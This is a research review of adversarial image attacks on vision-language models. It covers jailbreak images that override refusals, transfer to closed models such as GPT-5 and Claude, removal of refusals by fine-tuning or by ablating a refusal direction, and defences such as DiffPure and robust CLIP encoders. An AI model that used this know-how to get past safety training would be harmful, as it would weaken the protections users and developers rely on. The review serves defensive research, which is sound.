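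A larger automated test used 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. With an optimised image, the share of MiniGPT-4's continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic in some way rose from 34.8% to as much as 67.2%. InstructBLIP, also built on Vicuna, went from 34.2% to 61.3%. A version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had much more safety training, started at 9.2% but reached 52.3%. A second classifier gave different percentages but the same general pattern. However, this test measures how offensive the text is, and a model can continue an offensive passage without being asked for something it should refuse.

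For comparison, Qi and colleagues optimised 32 text tokens on the same sentences, matching the number of image tokens in MiniGPT-4. This took about 12 times as much computation as optimising an image, and the resulting text fitted the sentences less well than even the most tightly limited image. The text raised compliance in three categories but lowered it for violence and crime. The researchers note that a better text search might close the gap.

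### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a linear classifier to explain why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights are the gradient, so the largest possible rise in the score is, as before, ε times the sum of their sizes, which equals ε × n × m for n pixel values and weights of average size m. A LLaVA-1.5 image has 338,688 pixel values. If the weights average 0.001 in size and ε is 8/255, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score can rise by about 10.6. Changing a single pixel value by ε moves the score by about 0.00003 on average.

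If the score is the logarithm of the odds of some output, a rise of 10.6 increases its probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 80%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only about 0.02 if all the weights are equally large. This is why a model can process a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on an optimised one that looks cleaner.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out a gap in this argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Adding pixels increases both the effect of the attack and the score of the unaltered image, so the ratio between them need not change. When they enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear classifier became no easier to fool. They also built a linear classification task in which every change large enough to alter the classifier's decision was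 obvious to a person.

Even with many pixels, the attack is powerful only when the original score is small compared with the weights, a condition that *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states formally. If all the weights in the example were positive and the average pixel value were 0.5, the clean score would be about 169, and a shift of 10.6 would hardly matter. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in ordinary images, the score is small enough for aligned changes to overwhelm it.

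A VLM isn't linear either, and the linear approximation can fail surprisingly close to the starting image. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version in small image classifiers. If the linear account were right, the gradient would stay about the same along that line, but it differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. These networks were tiny compared with a VLM, so the figure doesn't apply to one, but there is no obvious reason to expect a much larger network to be closer to linear.

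For a VLM, then, the linear sum describes one small step fairly well, but it describes a whole attack of many steps poorly, especially at 64/255, a quarter of the full range of a pixel value. It also covers only a single score, whereas an answer is a sequence in which each token affects the next. Researchers have other explanations for adversarial images. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews one, that models rely on features that help predict the right answer but that small changes can reverse. None of these explanations, including the linear one, shows why an image optimised on insults should help with a request for disinformation.

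### What one image suggests about refusal

Qi and colleagues explain this through prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a frozen language model to a task by optimising its input. This can work about as well as changing the weights. On this view, the 66 sentences are examples of how a model with no safety training behaves, and the image comes to represent that behaviour in general. The backbone generalises from them as it would from a few examples of a harmless task.

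This would be easier if refusals of very different requests depended on a shared component. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports evidence of one in text-only chat models. Its method subtracts a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, which gives a direction in activation space. Removing this direction largely disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. If a backbone has a similar component, an image that suppresses it would weaken many refusals at once.

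A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), finds different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, other studies have found families of directions that control refusal, and a separate direction for recognising harm. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it, in which case an adversarial image would not need to disguise the request.

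Qi and colleagues did not look at activations, so the link between their image and a shared refusal component is a guess. Their results also don't fit well with the idea that the image simply turns refusal off. With the unlimited image, the share of continuations flagged as identity attacks rose from 2.7% to 17.4%, while the share flagged as sexually explicit rose only from 12.2% to 14.6%. The effect was strongest for text like the 66 sentences. I would expect a pure loss of refusal to be less selective, and the rise in toxic continuations suggests that the image also changed the kind of text the model tended to write.

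In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) still report images that override refusals across many requests, but they argue that earlier ones were fitted too closely to the model under attack.

### Shallow alignment or an exploitable input

These attacks may show that safety training is superficial. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On a benchmark of harmful instructions, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time. Before alignment training, the same model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% to 16.4% when the researchers forced it to begin with a refusal. When they instead gave aligned models the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the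 rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

This explanation fits Carlini and colleagues' attack very well. They optimised only for the beginning of the reply and found that once the model had started a harmful reply, it would continue without further help. The explanation accounts less well for Qi and colleagues' image, which they optimised to produce insults but which also changed how the model began its answers to unrelated requests.

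If shallow alignment is the problem, developers can address it through training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and reports better resistance to several text attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, with much of the gain well beyond the opening of the answer. Models may already have some of the needed ability to recognise harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that when the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn are inserted into a harmful answer, the activations at those tokens show clearer signs of recognising harm as the answer gets longer.

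The more pessimistic reading is that an attacker can exploit any input that has a gradient, however good the alignment. Image classifiers have the same weakness, and shallow alignment can't be the cause there because they have no alignment training. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, attacking a version of MiniGPT-4 whose backbone had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback took about as large a change to the image as attacking the version without it (2.71 against 2.51). Scale doesn't seem to help much either. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a study in which neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution made VLMs more robust.

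With a perturbation budget of 16/255, 30.3% of continuations from the LLaMA-2 version of LLaVA were toxic, compared with 53.6% for MiniGPT-4 and 61.3% for InstructBLIP. At 32/255, the rates were 52.3% for LLaVA and 59.4% for MiniGPT-4. LLaMA-2's stronger safety training kept toxicity lower under the smaller budget, but most of that advantage disappeared when the budget doubled.

I think both readings are partly right. Shallow training makes the attacker's job easier, since a few tokens are enough, and deeper training should make it harder. But the evidence for deepening comes from text attacks, and an attacker with gradients can optimise against the deeper model too. The pessimistic reading isn't proven either. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network can in principle represent a function that resists small changes, though ordinary training doesn't encourage it to learn one. Training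 on adversarial images is meant to. The most useful experiment would be to attack the same VLM before and after deepening its alignment, and measure how much larger ε has to be for the attack to succeed.

### An attacker who already has the weights

Someone with the model's weights can remove refusals without optimising an image. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. Another method, removing the refusal direction, needs no fine-tuning.

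I think this objection holds for people who run an open model on their own computers. Qi and colleagues list such offline misuse as a practical risk of their attack, but an adversarial image adds little to what these people could already do. Qi and colleagues also correctly point out that one universal image could spread online to users with no expertise, but so could a copy of the model with its refusals removed.

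The attack matters more when someone other than the attacker runs the model. An attacker cannot fine-tune a company's copy of an open model, but can download the same weights, use them to compute the image and submit it to the company's service. The company can, however, process the image before passing it to the model. Qi and colleagues tested one way of doing this, DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to clean it up. For the 64/255 image, this cut toxic continuations from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, depending on the amount of noise. The rate with an ordinary photograph was similar, at 34.8%. DiffPure worked less reliably on the 16/255 image, where between 37.5% and 49.8% of continuations remained toxic. The attacker in this test had not prepared for the defence, and Qi and colleagues warn that one who had might get around it.

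An attacker targeting a closed model must optimise the image on another model, so the threat depends on whether the image also works on the closed one.

In the other serious case, a third party supplies an image to an honest user's assistant. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads and writes a user's email. Fine-tuning a private copy would not help this attacker, who wants to redirect someone else's model. The perturbation budget matters most here because the image must not arouse suspicion, whereas a user attacking a chatbot can submit obvious noise.

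## Whether an adversarial image works on other models

An attack transfers if it also works on a model that played no part in the optimisation. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make adversarial images transfer between more than 40 open VLMs, and mostly failed. There were good reasons to expect transfer, since images that fool one image classifier often fool others, and text optimised on open language models had already worked on closed ones such as GPT-4.

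### Forty open models

Most of their models came from Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that combine different vision encoders, backbones and training data. The researchers built another 18 with newer backbones such as Llama 3 and Gemma. Earlier papers on image attacks had tested only a few VLMs each, often with backbones that had no safety training.

Each attack again searched for pixels that make harmful answers likely, this time across a whole set of requests and, in some runs, several models at once. Claude 3 Opus then graded the replies. A reply scored well only if it was harmful and would help someone carry out the request, so insults and nonsense did not count as jailbreaks.

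The researchers attacked 30 VLMs individually, and every attack succeeded on the model it targeted. The attacks worked about as quickly on models whose backbones had safety training as on those without it. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared the target's vision encoder or backbone.

They then attacked three groups of eight models. One image jailbroke all eight models in its group, in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but it failed on every model outside the group. This is surprising because attacking several models together had helped other kinds of attack transfer, and an image that works on eight different models should depend less on the peculiarities of each.

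Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images give the attacker too much freedom. Each of their images had 786,432 values, which allows about 10^1,900,000 different pictures, whereas the text attack that transferred to GPT-4 chose 20 tokens from roughly 10^100 combinations. The search may therefore find a picture that exploits eight models in eight unrelated ways. If so, optimizing the image against more models won't help much, but restricting the image might. They had too little computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they stress that they haven't ruled out transferable image jailbreaks.

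### Near-copies of the attacked model

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how similar two models must be for an adversarial image to work on both. They used four VLMs with the same encoder, backbone and initial projector weights. The first was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the other three on that data plus one or two more datasets, such as LRV-Instruction. An image optimised on the first model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the first model itself.

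Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. The researchers attacked a VLM after one pass through its training data, and it again scored about 87.5%. After three passes, it scored only about 40% with the same image, compared with about 30% without an attack.

Adversarial images made against a VLM trained in a single stage did not transfer at all to one trained in two stages, with the projector trained first, as in LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how image vectors enter the backbone is critical.

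Their most successful attack was on several near-copies at once. They took nine closely related VLMs and chose one at a time as the target. Transfer improved as they attacked one, two and then all eight of the others, and with eight the target's score came close to the maximum. The model with two training stages was again the exception and resisted even an attack on all eight others. The researchers admit they have no precise definition of "highly similar".

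These results matter most for products based on open models. A company that fine-tunes LLaVA is running a near-copy of a model that anyone can download, so an image optimised on the public version may partly work on the company's. When a developer trains a model privately from scratch, outsiders have no near-copy on which to optimise an image.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failure to transfer by distinguishing two kinds of attack. A data-space attack changes the input that every model receives, while a representation-space attack changes the numbers that one model computes internally. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer but representation-space attacks usually can't, because models represent the same thing with different numbers.

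They demonstrate this with a network that turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and multiplies them by a list of weights, w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network transforms the numbers with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts the weights to compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹ φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀ w

The second network's output is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)), which simplifies to w · φ(x). The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, so a data-space attack, which changes x, transfers perfectly between them.

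If the attacker instead adds the same vector d to both networks' internal numbers, the first network's output changes by w · d and the second's by w̃ · d, which equals w · (Qd). These changes are equal only if Q happens to leave the component of d along w unchanged.

For example, one network might represent an input as (3, 1) and have weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. A second network might represent the same input with the numbers reversed, as (1, 3), and have weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. Adding (1, 0) to the first network's representation raises its output to 4. Adding (1, 0) to the second network's representation gives (2, 3), and its output stays at 3.

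To estimate how much of an attack would typically carry over, Gupta and colleagues assume that Q is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. If the attacker can add a vector only up to a certain length, the best choice points in the same direction as w. The share of the effect that reaches the second network is then

R = w · (Qw) ÷ |w|² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so R is close to zero. Its typical size and the chance of a larger value are

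average |R| ≈ √(2 ÷ πH)

probability that |R| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² ÷ 2)

Many language models with about 7 billion parameters use vectors of H = 4,096 numbers, which makes the average size of R √(2 ÷ 12,868), or about 1.2%. An attack that raises the first network's score by 10 would typically change the second network's score by about 0.12, and half the time it would lower it. The chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is at most 2 exp(−20.475), or less than 3 in a billion.

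These figures depend on the assumption of a random rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ in more complicated ways. Real networks may also differ less than a random rotation implies, since developers train them on overlapping data. The calculation shows how completely transfer can fail between two models that behave identically, but it does not predict a success rate for any actual pair.

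Whether an image belongs on the representation side is also debatable, because two VLMs can receive the same pixels, just as they can receive the same text. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the backbone's native input, while an image reaches it through an encoder and a projector and so acts more like a direct change to the backbone's activations. This is plausible for models built like LLaVA. But in the proof, pixels count as shared input only when both networks compute the same function of them, and two VLMs may respond similarly to ordinary photographs but quite differently to optimised noise. The experiments therefore support the explanation better than the proof does.

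### Testing the explanation

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Pixel changes that made some of the classifiers mistake one class for another worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the rest. Changes to the classifiers' internal layers worked on the attacked classifiers but much less often on the others. Attacks on the first layer occasionally transferred in part, perhaps because the classifiers had diverged least there.

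The attacks on language models used soft prompts, which are optimised vectors that go into the backbone alongside the word vectors, much as image tokens do. The attacks' strength varied a good deal with the random seed, and even the strong ones almost always failed on other models with vectors of the same length.

They also optimised text strings on pairs of Prismatic VLMs, the suite on which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer, and tested the strings on 14 others. Success on the new models ranged from 0% to 100%. A shared backbone seemed to help, while a shared vision encoder made little difference. This is the closest comparison between image and text attacks, and the text attacks transferred better, although results varied too widely for an attacker to count on success against any particular model.

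The theory also predicts that representation-space attacks should transfer between models whose internal representations are similar. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. The average cosine similarity between the versions' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently between versions, often with no loss of effectiveness.

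A second measure of similarity, CKA, was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. CKA compares the overall arrangement of the representations and ignores rotations, so if rotations prevent transfer, a high CKA score should not be enough for an attack to transfer. The failed soft prompts are consistent with this.

In VLMs, Gupta and colleagues traced the mismatch to the projector. No two VLMs they compared had similar image vectors just after projection, but VLMs with the same kind of backbone had very similar ones by the final layer. The attack did transfer when the researchers optimised the projected vectors directly, bypassing the encoder and projector. This shows what blocks transfer, but it doesn't give outside attackers a way round it, because they can upload a picture but cannot change the projected vectors directly. The result is also consistent with the model with two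 training stages, whose projector had developed separately.

The experiments cover only VLMs with a separate encoder and projector. Gupta and colleagues cite Rando and others, who also failed to transfer image jailbreaks between versions of Chameleon, a model trained on images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these versions also represent images differently from one another, but they did not check. They also cite evidence that models' representations become more alike as models grow. If that continues, the mismatch that now limits these attacks could shrink.

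### What counts as a successful attack

Niu and colleagues (2024) had reported image jailbreaks that did transfer, using a set of requests that Schaeffer and colleagues also used. Schaeffer and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from scoring. Niu's team counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with one of a list of refusal phrases, so a model that wrote nonsense could count as jailbroken. They also added together three kinds of success, including replies that only repeated or rephrased the request.

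The larger problem was that Niu and colleagues did not report how often the models complied without an optimised image. Their success rate for the first LLaVA was about 25%, roughly the rate Schaeffer and colleagues found across their own VLMs with no attack. Schaeffer and colleagues also gave LLaVA one of the published example requests without any image, and the model wrote almost the same harmful article, so the image had apparently made no difference in that example.

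The definition can change a result far more than this. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, scored a single set of answers in several ways. They altered seven pictures, with ε set to 16/255, to make four small open VLMs mention a chosen phrase in reply to harmless questions. The seven phrases included a web address and a false claim about an election. They compared each of 6,615 answers with the model's answer about the unaltered picture:

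| What counts as success | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The wording differs noticeably from the original answer | About 4,390 | 66.4% |
| An AI judge finds the answer substantially or completely different | About 3,080 | 46.6% |
| The answer contains anything related to the attacker's phrase | 50 | 0.756% |
| The answer contains the phrase or a close equivalent | 19 | 0.287% |
| The answer contains the phrase itself | 2 | 0.030% |

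The same experiment can therefore produce a headline figure of 66% or 0.03%. An answer in the first row might describe a code editor as a web browser. In one of the two exact successes, the model made that mistake and also gave the attacker's web address. In a weaker case, the target phrase was a request for a card number, and the model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number on it.

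Even the 66.4% is an average of very different results. Three of the models gave noticeably different answers at least 98.6% of the time, while the fourth, BLIP-2, never did. BLIP-2 shrinks the picture and compresses it into 32 vectors before the language model receives it, which may remove the perturbation. Liu and Lao also suspect that their method suited BLIP-2 poorly, but they did not run the test that could distinguish between these explanations.

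The first row probably overstates the damage as well. An answer counts as changed even if only the wording differs, and for one model the rate fell from 100% to 56.2% when the AI judge looked for a substantial change. Liu and Lao also did not compare their images with random noise of the same strength, so some answers might have changed without any optimisation.

Liu and Lao's low success rates do not show that chosen phrases are hard to produce in general, because Carlini and colleagues produced them every time when they had full access to the model and no effective limit on changes to the image. Liu and Lao believe that the final step of their method erases much of the specific wording. Their experiment also does not test transfer, since they made the images using the same four models they tested.

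### Jailbreaks on closed models

Cui and colleagues report how often models comply without an attack, which Niu and colleagues left out. They first repeated Qi and colleagues' attack, optimising an image on one open VLM and trying it on five others. The five complied with 5.6% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard set, compared with 6.0% without the attack. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding.

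Their own attack, which restricts the image, did much better on open models. They tested it on closed models too, using a milder selection of requests:

| Target | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Five open VLMs, average on AdvBench | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

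The result for open models shows that an image optimised on a single model can transfer to others that are not near-copies, which Schaeffer and colleagues failed to achieve. However, the attack also adds fixed wording to every request, and this wording accounts for some of the compliance. On four of the open models, the wording without the optimised image raised average compliance on AdvBench to 25.5%, while the full attack reached 57.6%. On LLaVA-1.6, the wording alone reached 91.2%, and the image added less than two points.

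The three small commercial models complied more often under attack, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with about 50 test requests per model, so each increase would be only five to seven answers. Cui and colleagues report the effect of the wording alone only for open models, so the wording might explain part of these increases too.

The attack showed no sign of transferring to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. If there were 50 requests, GPT-5 complied with one more under attack than without it, and Claude with five fewer. The rates without an attack may overstate how readily these models comply with harmful requests. Cui and colleagues had left out the most harmful requests to limit the risk of misuse and of being blocked by the companies, and some of the remaining requests may have been close to acceptable.

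Cui and colleagues optimised the image on a model with 7 billion parameters, and they think the gap in size explains the resistance. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved when they used a larger model to make the image or attacked a smaller one. They did not have the computing power to try a model near the size of GPT-5. Better safety training or added filters could explain the resistance equally well, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

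*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) claims higher success rates on the newer GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than an earlier attack. Its attacker may also query the target model, so these rates can't be attributed to transfer alone.

### Changing what a model reports seeing

Adversarial images that make a model misidentify a picture seem to transfer to other models more often than image jailbreaks do. Such an attack might alter a photograph of apples so that a model reports a sailing boat, which could be enough to mislead a user without a jailbreak. Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed earlier work on adversarial images and listed two papers on this type of attack, one of them a study of Google's Bard. They marked both as showing transfer. For most of the jailbreak papers with a recorded result, they marked transfer as failed or mixed.

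More recent papers make stronger claims. Liu and Lao describe AnyAttack, a system for producing such perturbations, as effective against closed frontier models. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 paper whose title claims a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. That figure counts wrong descriptions rather than harmful answers, so it is not comparable with a jailbreak rate. In the only closed-model test in *VisInject*, the attack failed. Liu and Lao uploaded their most successful picture to GPT-4o once, and the model noted the distortion, read the code correctly and did not mention the web address. They kept no transcript.

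Attacks that make a model misdescribe an image may transfer better than jailbreaks because models differ less in how they recognise objects than in what makes them misbehave. Developers train vision encoders on similar collections of captioned images, so different encoders learn many of the same cues for a boat. If a perturbation adds enough of those cues to a picture of apples, each model can mistake the apples for a boat through its usual processing. A jailbreak has to push the backbone into behaviour that its training discouraged, and the vectors that do this in one model may not work in another. Gupta and colleagues' results with classifiers fit this explanation, since their pixel attacks changed which object the networks recognised and did transfer.

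Safety measures also give less protection against misdescription. A question about what is in a photograph doesn't call for a refusal, and a filter for harmful text won't flag a mistaken answer about a boat.

This explanation still lacks a direct test. Researchers would need to optimise two images on the same open models with the same perturbation budget, one to produce a false description and one to produce a jailbreak, and then test both on the same closed models. If the false description transferred and the jailbreak did not, the weakness the models share would most likely be in their vision encoders, which refusal training for the backbone does not change.

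## Training the vision encoder on adversarial images

If different models share a weakness in their vision encoders, fixing the encoder might protect all of them. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of such a weakness. The researchers altered photographs so that OpenFlamingo, an open model similar to Flamingo, would caption them badly. They then gave the same photographs to LLaVA-1.5, which has a different backbone but the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's CIDEr score, which measures how closely its captions resemble human ones, fell from 115.5 to 25.5. When the researchers replaced LLaVA's encoder with one they had trained on adversarial images, the altered photographs barely lowered its score.

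This attack only had to make captions worse, so it doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that their jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder.

### Finding the worst image and training on it

In adversarial training, the software attacks the model throughout its training. For each training image x with correct output y, it searches for the permitted change δ that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error:

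minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

L is the penalty for a wrong output. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a network of this size, so the software takes a few gradient steps and trains on the worst image it finds. The search may miss worse images within the budget. Each step also needs another pass through the network. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that adversarial training often adds five to ten times as much computation.

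An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP's encoder to correctly classify adversarially altered ImageNet photographs. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that this distorts the encoder's output for anything outside ImageNet's categories. TeCoA also scores the encoder's output vectors only by their direction, so their lengths can change during training, and a VLM's projector is sensitive to length.

Their own method, FARE, uses the original encoder's output as the target. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the one in training, the loss for an image is

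max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Suppose the original encoder turns a clean photograph into (3, 1), and the new one turns the worst altered version into (1, 2). The loss is 2² + 1² = 5. The photograph needs no label, because the original encoder supplies the target.

The permitted changes include leaving the image unaltered, so a small loss also means that the two encoders produce nearly the same vectors for clean images. A developer can therefore swap the encoders without retraining the projector or backbone, which receive those vectors. Training FARE took two passes through ImageNet, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

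In practice the loss stays well above zero, and the new encoder is worse on clean images. Schlarmann and colleagues trained versions with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 and attacked each one directly, with full access to its weights:

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Captions (CIDEr), clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
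| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |

FARE costs LLaVA 6 points of accuracy on ordinary questions, and an attacker can still cut its accuracy by more than half.

### Chosen captions and jailbreak images

FARE does much better when the attacker needs an exact sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen captions, each on 25 photographs. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded all 150 times, even at the smaller budget of 2/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the attack never succeeded at either budget.

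The protection weakens at larger budgets. Wang, Xie and colleagues made 60 attempts on the same type of encoder and succeeded once at 8/255 and 39 times at 16/255. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that attacks on FARE largely succeeded even at 8/255. They used twice as many search steps, different captions and a FARE encoder retrained for larger images, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Schlarmann and colleagues found that a shorter search made their attack much less successful, so a low success rate may only mean that the attacker stopped early.

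A model can avoid producing the attacker's sentence and still give a wrong answer. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' tests at 4/255, TeCoA never gave the attacker's caption, but its captions scored only 65.2 on CIDEr, compared with 80.4 for FARE.

For jailbreaks, Schlarmann and colleagues repeated Qi and colleagues' attack, optimising a separate image against each version of LLaVA. These are the numbers of harmful requests, out of 40, with which each version complied:

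| Image | Original CLIP | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

FARE removed most of the attack's effect at 16/255 and 32/255, which are much larger perturbations than it was trained on. It did not stop LLaVA from accepting the requests it already accepted with an ordinary picture. At 64/255, six of the ten additional successes against FARE were attacks on people's identity. Most of the sentences used to optimise the image also contained such attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, since better jailbreak methods could appear.

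*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) describes a variant that puts the clean and altered images through the same encoder and maximises the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors. An encoder could score perfectly by giving every image the same vector, so the method discourages this by holding one vector fixed while it adjusts the other, then swapping them. Unlike FARE's loss, this one has no term that ties the new encoder to the original. It also ignores vector length, the same problem that Schlarmann and colleagues identified in TeCoA.

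In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Hossain and Imteaj report that an encoder called Sim-CLIP+ resists jailbreak images better than FARE. In one test on a Vicuna-based LLaVA, the attack succeeded 34% of the time with the original encoder, 24% with FARE and 19.3% with Sim-CLIP+. The test had 25 requests, so FARE and Sim-CLIP+ differed by about one request. They also optimised the images on other models, not against Sim-CLIP+, which makes the test much easier to pass.

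### Adversarial images from the start

FARE has to stay close to an encoder that was never robust. Wang, Xie and colleagues avoided this constraint by training a new CLIP-style encoder on adversarial images from the beginning. They altered each picture to make it match the wrong captions and trained the encoder to match it to the right one. Training covered about 5.8 billion image samples, mostly at low resolution to save computation, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

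They then built a LLaVA model around this encoder. In some versions they also used adversarial images during instruction tuning, altering each picture to make the model predict wrong words. Under attack at 8/255, the version with only the robust encoder scored 76.4 on COCO captions, compared with 30.4 for FARE. On unaltered images it scored 120.1, close to the original LLaVA's 121.7. Adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 raised the score under attack to 81.3 but lowered the score on unaltered images to 108.6. With this tuning, the model gave the attacker's chosen caption in only 2 of 60 attempts at 16/255.

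The new encoder was larger than FARE's, so its size may account for some of the gain. Malik and colleagues made a fairer comparison with AdvXLCLIP-L, a public encoder of the same size as the original CLIP that had also trained on adversarial images and captions from the web. They averaged results over two captioning and four question-answering datasets, and used a stronger attack than in most earlier tests:

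| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 | POPE F1, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% | 86.4% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% | 77.1% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% | 74.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 83.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 84.8% |

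Encoder size can't explain the lead over FARE here. Malik and colleagues attribute it to adversarial training on images paired with text, and say that scale alone isn't enough. They cite an encoder trained only on ImageNet, which scored 7.3 on captions under the same attack. That encoder was also smaller and had seen far less data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of text from that of scale.

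Adversarial instruction tuning works only with an encoder that is already robust. When Malik and colleagues tried it with the original CLIP, the caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the strongest attack reached zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues also got an unusable model. This is likely because an ordinary encoder extracts almost no usable information from attacked images, so training on them teaches the backbone to answer from the text.

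Other recent work still fine-tunes an already trained CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adds guidance from text to adversarial fine-tuning. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines FARE's loss with one that pulls each altered image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. Each training step takes about 2% longer than FARE's. Under attacks of size 4/255, average question accuracy rose from 23.6% to 24.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. This gain is far smaller than those from training on adversarial images from the start.

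### Do robust encoders reduce hallucination?

Wang, Xie and colleagues say their models hallucinate far less, and Malik and colleagues say robust training improves the link between answers and images. Both are comparing against earlier robust encoders, and the original CLIP still had the highest F1 in all three studies that tested it on POPE. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' tests, the original CLIP scored 85.9%, their own models scored between 83.0% and 84.8%, and FARE scored 77.8%.

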